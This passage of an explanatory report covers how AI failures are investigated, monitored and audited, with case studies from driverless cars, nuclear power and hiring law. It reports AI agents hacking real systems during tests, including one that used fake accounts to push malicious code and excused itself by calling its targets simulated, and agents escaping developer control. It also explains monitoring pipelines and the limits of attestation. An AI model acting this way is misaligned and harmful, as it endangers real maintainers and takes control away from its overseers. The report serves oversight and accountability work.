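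Investigators also need the logs to still exist when they ask for them. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to store nothing by default for some approved customers. If the shop discovered in February that its agent had gone wrong at Christmas, the developer's logs might already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a standard period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and storing them for longer where agents can spend money or do other serious damage. Longer storage puts more of customers' private messages at risk, so it needs tight controls on who can read them.

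Training data can help explain where a behaviour came from. Investigators could use an AI classifier to search for similar incidents during training and see whether the training had rewarded them. A more thorough test would be for the developer to retrain the model without part of the data and check whether the behaviour disappears, though this would be expensive for a large model.

#### Why transcripts are not enough

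Anthropic's own investigations show why it matters whether investigators can run the model. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that their environment was simulated.

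In September, Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had edited the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points partway through. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Someone who read only the original transcript could have accepted the model's excuse, as Anthropic did at first. Anthropic also examined the training and found no single root cause.

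Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering records for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident dates and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are clearly better than OpenAI's, but METR still has this access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

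### The UK institute's incident

The unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, mentioned earlier, came to light on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had given the models internet access to find out the most dangerous things they could do.

Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unauthorised actions, which it took in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to put malicious code into a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says nobody was harmed.

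When AISI disclosed the incident in August, its researchers did not yet know to what extent the agents had believed they were in a fictional test (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published their accounts on the same day in October. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if the model has written that it believes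 it is in a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. AISI had left the internet connection open, so it had a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour, while Anthropic had built the model and had a reason to emphasise the connection. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than either account alone, especially as Anthropic's conclusion went against its own interest.

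Newer Claude models attacked less often, but the reason is disputed. Anthropic may have made progress on the fault behind the incident through better training, or the models may have become better at recognising a test, in which case they might behave just as badly towards a real maintainer. More simulations of the same kind are unlikely to settle the question, and no equivalent of the NTSB has the legal power to examine both the institute's test systems and Anthropic's training records.

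## Monitoring after release and measuring failure rates

An investigation can begin only after somebody notices a failure. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, although it was running them. A shop or hospital that uses someone else's model has fewer specialists watching for trouble and can see less of what the model is doing.

### How failures come to light

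Many AI services have a live filter that checks each message entering or leaving the model and can block it. The filter has a fraction of a second to decide, so it makes many mistakes. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, the conversations it flags then go to a slower classifier that uses more computation, and staff check the alerts that remain.

Suppose the refund agent holds 200,000 conversations a day and gives out a customer's address in 20 of them. A filter that catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else raises about 2,018 alerts, of which 18 are real. The shop is unlikely to pay anyone to read them all. If a slower classifier then checks the alerts and keeps 95% of the real leaks and 1% of the false alarms, staff have about 37 conversations to read, and nearly half of them are leaks. This assumes that the filter and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, which is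 optimistic if both run on the same model. If the filter flags messages without blocking them, the addresses have already been sent by the time staff review the conversations.

Some failures are invisible in a single conversation. If an AI agent refuses 12% of refund requests written in English and 19% of those in Polish, each refusal may look reasonable, and only someone who analyses the logs in bulk will find the difference. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers study how the system behaves over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it. They warn that giving overseers responsibility but no power to intervene creates an illusion of control.

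Customers and staff report many incidents that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%. Microsoft had adapted many of them from monitors for older services, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

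Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 85.5% involved degraded performance or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters. One monitor raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour, but a call that returns a fluent wrong answer counts as successful. Users often had to report bad output, so people probably make more than 38.3% of the detections for the failures that would hurt the refund agent's customers.

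*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) separates operational monitoring, which checks that the service stays up, from functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended. Its other four categories cover human factors, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. A company can do operational monitoring very well and still know almost nothing about the other five categories.

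Detection also achieves little unless someone acts on it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and the company reviewed them and banned the account. OpenAI did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. Police later identified the user as the suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have alerted the police in time, but it would also have sent them the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting.

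### Privacy, and what each company can see

Filters, reviewers and log analysis all need access to what people type. The refund agent's logs contain names, addresses and purchases, and the logs of the hospital's discharge tool would contain diagnoses. Removing names doesn't fully protect people because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes still identify them. There is also a market for such data, and the AI Incident Database lists a browser extension that reportedly collected private chatbot conversations and shared them with data brokers.

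The shop could limit the intrusion on customers' privacy by keeping only the flagged conversations and a random 1% of the others. But the filter misses two address leaks a day, and a 1% sample would include one about every 50 days. Keeping fewer conversations gives customers more privacy, but the shop takes longer to discover that it is leaking some of their addresses.

Even with complete logs, neither company sees everything. The developer can see the text that passes through its model at all hundred shops, except any that have arranged for it to store nothing, so it might notice the same strange request at thirty of them. It doesn't know whether a payment went out or whether the customer was entitled to it. The shop knows both and receives the complaints, but it can't see what happens at the other 99 shops or whether the developer recently changed something. Sidhu and colleagues leave open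 how companies should share the work. As a modest start, the developer could announce every version change, and the shop could report confirmed failures with the time and version.

### Is this the system that was assessed?

Audit findings no longer apply once a system changes, so the payment company needs to know that the agent now handling refunds is the one the testers examined. Companies can give outsiders several kinds of evidence that the agent is the same.

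The simplest form of monitoring after release is a version record, a dated list of the models, instructions, tools and permissions in use. It is useful because it can cover the whole deployed system, but it relies on the company's own reporting.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. An auditor can therefore store a model's fingerprint instead of the model itself, and later check whether the file in use still matches. A mismatch may be innocent, since developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the file much more than the behaviour.

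Hardware attestation ties the fingerprint to a machine. The processor contains a secret key installed at the factory. It takes a fingerprint of the software as the software loads, adds a random number that the outsider has just sent, and signs the result with the key. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer. The outsider then checks the signature against the chipmaker's public certificate.

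| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | What the company says it was running, and when | Whether the record is true and complete |
| Fingerprint | This file is identical to the one the auditor examined | Whether this file is the one answering customers |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine processor loaded the approved software | Whether customers' requests go to that machine, and whether anyone has tampered with it |

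A dishonest company could keep one attested machine for inspectors and serve its customers from others. Customers can guard against this by encrypting their requests with a key that only the attested machine holds. Tampering is harder to rule out. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted signing keys from some widely used processors, and a company has physical access to its own servers. Even a perfect attestation of the developer's machines would also not reveal that the shop had raised its refund limit.

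Ansari rates twenty methods for monitoring deployed AI, verifying it or enforcing rules on it, and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. But calling these methods ready assumes that the deployer cooperates, and none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that wants to cheat. Without cooperation, an outsider can still send the system a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those from the original assessment. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the outsider has to compare many answers statistically, and a small change could easily go unnoticed.

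### Why incident counts mislead

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as counts of pilots' reports to NASA. They depend on three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of being reported

Suppose that customers hold 1 million conversations with shopping agents in one year, 1,000 of them cause harm, and people report one harmful conversation in ten. A database receives 100 reports. The next year it receives 200, exposure has tripled to 3 million conversations, and people still report one in ten. There were then 2,000 harmful conversations, and the rate has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500. Relative to the first year, the rate is

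2 ÷ (3 × 1) = 2/3

so it has dropped by a third even though reports have doubled. The doubling is real too, since twice as many conversations caused harm. A regulator deciding how many victims need help should look at the total, and a shop deciding whether to use an agent should look at the rate.

Suppose that journalists lost interest and the chance of a harmful conversation being reported halved. The same 200 reports would mean 4,000 harmful conversations, and the rate would have risen by a third, because 2 ÷ (3 × 0.5) = 4/3. Nobody can distinguish these two years by the number of reports alone.

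### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database collects allegations of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly from news articles that volunteers submit. Its editors check each submission and decide by hand whether it belongs to an incident already on file (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*). By late November 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached at least 1,836. An incident can have one report or dozens (a shooting in British Columbia has 45), so counting reports would mainly measure publicity.

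Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents in this database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Use of AI also grew greatly over those years, so the rate of harm per use could have risen, stayed steady or fallen.

Incident records also depend on a small group of people. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains how one editor's curiosity can affect which incidents are recorded. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

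The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software gathers its entries from clusters of news stories. A language model labels each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor listed about 17,600 entries in mid-September 2026 and, according to the OECD, about 19,500 at the start of December. Many entries warn of events that have not happened. The September entries include a United Nations official's call for regulation, and two entries dated the same day about AI company leaders agreeing that development should slow down.

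Duplicates can greatly inflate incident counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that a search of the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm found 77 entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained. The monitor groups articles within a moving four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit or a long magazine feature published months later can appear as a new event.

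Both databases also miss most harm. Before an incident appears, somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone, and then a journalist or volunteer must pick it up. If there were six such steps and half the remaining cases got through each, under 2% would reach the database. Shocking events in English-speaking countries are the most likely to be included. Harm that is hard to notice, such as a credit-scoring model penalising certain postcodes, will probably never appear.

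The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. Shares adjust for the growth in AI news, but they still measure media attention. A month with many product launches would lower the share of incidents without making anyone safer. Incident databases are better suited to showing what kinds of failure can happen, as NASA's reports from pilots do.

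### Estimating harm per use

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a method for working with poor data. The analyst first writes a precise question covering who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using direct measurements if any exist, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer.

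Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together place the problem in one of four categories:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Mitigating: keep a close watch |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

The researchers tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source records these conversations, so the researchers combined estimates of the number of American users with figures from OpenAI. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers inferred that ChatGPT's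 responses were bad in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had changed its models.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled and harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per use fell by nearly half and the category is "Mitigating". The researchers then simulated errors of about a factor of two in the harm figures and about 1.5 in the exposure figures. The result was still "Mitigating" in 58.6% of the simulations, "Escalating" in 9.8%, and too unclear to classify in 31.6%. The label is more reassuring than it should be, since there were an estimated 1.6 million more bad conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

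The improvement also depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own models. The researchers calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so any fall in the rate had to come from that share. OpenAI measured the share on "challenging" conversations, so the levels may be too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that every other chatbot improved at the same pace, which seems doubtful for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users.

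Deliberate harm is even harder to measure this way. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified, because attackers do not publish how often they try and fail. The exercise still shows which figures are missing. Chatbot companies know how many conversations they host, and could publish the number of sensitive ones and the results of checks on a random sample.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars come closer than most AI to having a usable failure rate, because companies record the miles driven and serious crashes are hard to hide. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises.

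NHTSA's crash-reporting order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. In June 2025 the agency extended this to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of minor driverless crashes with expected property damage of $1,000 or less, and of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. This spares companies some paperwork, but a drop in reports between 2024 and 2026 could come from the new thresholds alone. NHTSA does not collect miles driven under the order, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage from another source, usually the company.

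#### Cruise's missing detail

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. According to lawyers Cruise hired to investigate, its staff tried to play a full video to officials, but connection problems interrupted it and the staff did not describe what the officials might have missed. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid another $500,000 after admitting to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

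A crash count would have been correct with or without the detail about the dragging. But the dragging was the part of the incident for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible, since another driver had caused the first collision. Regulators who see only totals could miss a failure like this one, so they also need the power to demand the recordings.

#### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes the most detailed failure rates. Its researchers compared the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel by January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault. By September 2025, with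 127 million miles driven, the company estimated a reduction of about 90% in the most serious crashes.

The figures for human drivers came mainly from police records and official estimates of miles driven. The researchers limited them to similar streets and adjusted them for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most and for unreported minor injuries. This makes the comparison much fairer than one with a national average, which would include rural roads and motorways.

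The estimated 85% reduction is still imprecise. Waymo's cars had two crashes of the most serious kind, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 39% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that.

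Critics object that Waymo employees did the analysis, although other researchers can check the crash reports that the company must file. They also object to the comparison group, which includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The average driver is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary driving would reduce injuries, but a careful, sober person with a new car needs a comparison with safer drivers.

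The rate also describes past driving. Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, so half of those miles came in about seven months. If a software update made the cars worse, a lifetime average would hide the change behind years of good miles. The study covered ordinary streets, but Waymo's cars have since begun using freeways, where speeds are higher.

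Crash rates leave out some failures. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes reports of Waymo cars that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, drove into closed freeway construction zones, and entered a flooded road in San Antonio, where the water swept one away.

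## What makes companies accept checks and act on them

Waymo files crash reports because a regulator orders it to. It also publishes crash rates voluntarily, presumably to give cities and passengers more reason to trust its cars. Other companies accept checks because someone might sue them over a failure they should have caught, or because an insurer wants evidence before covering them. American nuclear operators have faced all of these pressures since 1979.

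### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and ruined the reactor, which had been in commercial service for three months. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough. GAO, Congress's auditor, recounted in 1991 that the commission had told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

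INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes operators and engineers on loan from other utilities, who spend about two weeks watching their counterparts work as well as reading records. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, where an executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face the others.

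Other nuclear plant owners care about a plant's safety because they share the industry's reputation and part of the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each large American reactor may have to pay up to about $166 million towards claims from an accident at somebody else's plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*.

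Insurance adds to the pressure. Utilities must join INPO to get cover from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that INPO's inspections now also influence whom the insurer covers and at what price.

Executives from the utilities that INPO evaluates also run it. An older edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member utilities, elected by the members. Such a body could easily become lenient, but the regulator's power to close a plant gives utilities one reason to take INPO seriously. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised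 the plant's management for years with little effect. During the shutdown, INPO told the utility's board that its reform plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

#### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. They also have far fewer emergency shutdowns. These figures are encouraging because a well-run plant tends to be both reliable and safe. But every American operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

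Other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC required new training and equipment after 1979. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies bought up reactors that utilities had run individually. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that this deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. The industry's own lobby group, NEI, credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and regulation focused on the largest risks in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

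American power reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a rate as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years for today's 94 reactors.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

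### Which conditions AI companies share

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few members, easy to identify | Yes | Yes, except for people who modify open models |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Partial |
| Little competition between members | Yes in 1979, when most utilities were local monopolies | No |
| Agreed good practice | Fairly good, for a few reactor designs | Thin, and it changes with each generation of models |
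| A regulator that can shut a member down | Yes | Not in the United States |
| A mutual insurer | Yes | No |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies share a reputation to an extent people often overlook, so a disaster at one would hurt them all. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* suggests stressing this shared exposure, peer pressure and the threat of regulation to encourage similar self-policing in AI. Its author, Cristian Trout, was working for an AI insurer by January 2026, which is a reason to be slightly more skeptical of the optimism about insurance.

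The argument depends on how the public interprets an accident. If people conclude that AI is dangerous, every developer loses and has a reason to police the others, but if they conclude that one company was careless, its rivals gain customers. The attack on Hugging Face produced some of both reactions. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta made the problem look industry-wide, but California has sued only OpenAI.

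Competition seems the bigger obstacle. In 1979 a utility in Georgia didn't compete with one in Ohio, so it lost nothing by teaching the other to run a reactor better. An AI developer that lent engineers to inspect a rival would worry about what information they brought back. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often reject the comparison, Hatz reports, because AI is a general-purpose technology, develops quickly and leaves experts disagreeing about the risks. Hatz replies that differences can be informative too, since they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. By that standard, the lesson of INPO is that AI companies are unlikely to copy it successfully without a regulator that can stop a member from operating.

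### A mandate that produced few audits

A law can require checks, and New York City was the first place to require them for bias in commercial AI. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

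The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If it picks 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

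Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Nobody can say how many of the rest broke the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have no automated hiring tool, or one that the city's rules don't cover. The rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and don't have to disclose their decision.

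Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason not to publish them, because a rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence of discrimination.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer department enforced the law. The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in the law's first two years. This is unsurprising, since rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked the applications. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one likely violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 when they checked the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline about the law, three quarters of their calls never reached the right office.

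The penalties look adequate until one allows for the chance of being caught. An employer can owe up to $500 for the first day of violation and $1,500 for each later day, or about $546,500 for a year. Suppose that an audit costs $20,000. An employer that thinks only about money will skip it if the chance of paying the full fine is below

20,000 ÷ 546,500 ≈ 3.7%

With two complaints in two years, most employers could reasonably have estimated the chance to be lower than that. The city could raise the chance without raising the fine by making every large employer state whether it uses a covered tool, and then checking a random sample of the answers.

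### Audit duties for frontier developers

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls this the first such state requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law should avoid New York City's worst problem, because there are few large frontier developers and everyone knows who they are. Officials can spot a missing audit much more easily among ten than among several thousand. They will find it harder to tell whether the audits they receive are any good.

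Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. A search could plausibly fail because the field has only a few hundred specialists, but a company that doesn't want an outside evaluator may not search hard.

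No federal law in the United States requires an outside audit. Three proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before release, while a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of that draft's measures would start after 18 months.

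#### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. The vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. On 29 September 2026 the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. It describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

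1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These include making sure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

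The fourth layer matters most for whether a company acts on an audit. A finding that reaches only the team responsible for the problem can go unaddressed, as the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case did. But directors who have been warned in writing will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January as well. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time, receive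 the report years later and still have done what it agreed to do.

The safety accord between the White House and major AI developers carries no penalty for breaking it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

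The leading companies made similar promises in 2023, including testing by outsiders as well as their own staff. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. Wang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 companies on how well their public behaviour matched the promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores depend on what companies made public as much as on what they did.

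A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. If a developer falsely tells customers that an outside auditor monitors its safety controls, a state can sue the developer for deceiving them. California is using a similar argument against OpenAI.

### Liability and the California suit

Liability makes a company pay for harm, which gives it a reason to spend money on prevention. Suppose better monitoring costs a developer $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million attack by its agents from 3% to 1%. The monitoring is worth buying if the developer would have to pay for the attack, because it saves the developer $2 million a year on average, but if victims bear the cost, the developer saves $1 million a year by not buying it.

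On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, broad laws rather than the state's new AI statute. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets a court order anyone responsible for a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the community, to remove the danger. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the nuisance claim.

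The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges in its complaint that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behave unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards and ran them in a flawed test environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public by claiming to test under strict control, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

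No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major lab has found. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports both sides. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta show that the spokesman's second point is partly true. But a common failure can still be negligent, and a court may give more weight to what OpenAI knew than to its rivals' conduct.

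The size of the fine would depend on how a court counted violations. California's law on deceptive practices allows up to $2,500 for each one, so the maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than any fine. In privacy cases, federal regulators have often made companies accept outside assessments for 20 years. But such orders don't always work. Facebook's assessor approved its privacy controls for a period in which the company already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

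A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. A court can compel the company to disclose more. METR, which investigated the same attack by agreement with OpenAI, had to accept the dates and redactions the company wanted.

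Liability may discourage checks as well as encourage them. In its complaint, the state uses OpenAI's published warnings and safety promises against it, so a lawyer might advise another developer to promise less and write down fewer doubts. An audit report that lists unresolved problems would also give a future plaintiff strong evidence. But not knowing about problems is a poor defence in this case, because the state argues largely that OpenAI should have been watching.

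The incentive from liability is also weakest for the worst harms. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws lessons from nuclear power because some AI failures, like some reactor accidents, could cost more than anyone can pay. If a company worth $300 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $3 billion. The Price-Anderson Act partly addresses this by making all reactor owners contribute to compensation, though it also caps what they owe.

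Investors have noticed the smaller risks. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and the lawyers who brought it argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

### Insurance and its exclusions

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Suppose an insurer expects the refund agent to cost it $60,000 a year in claims, or $25,000 if testers examine the agent and the shop fixes what they find. The insurer can offer a discount of up to $35,000 for the testing. If testing costs $20,000, the shop will buy it even if it doesn't care much about safety for its own sake.

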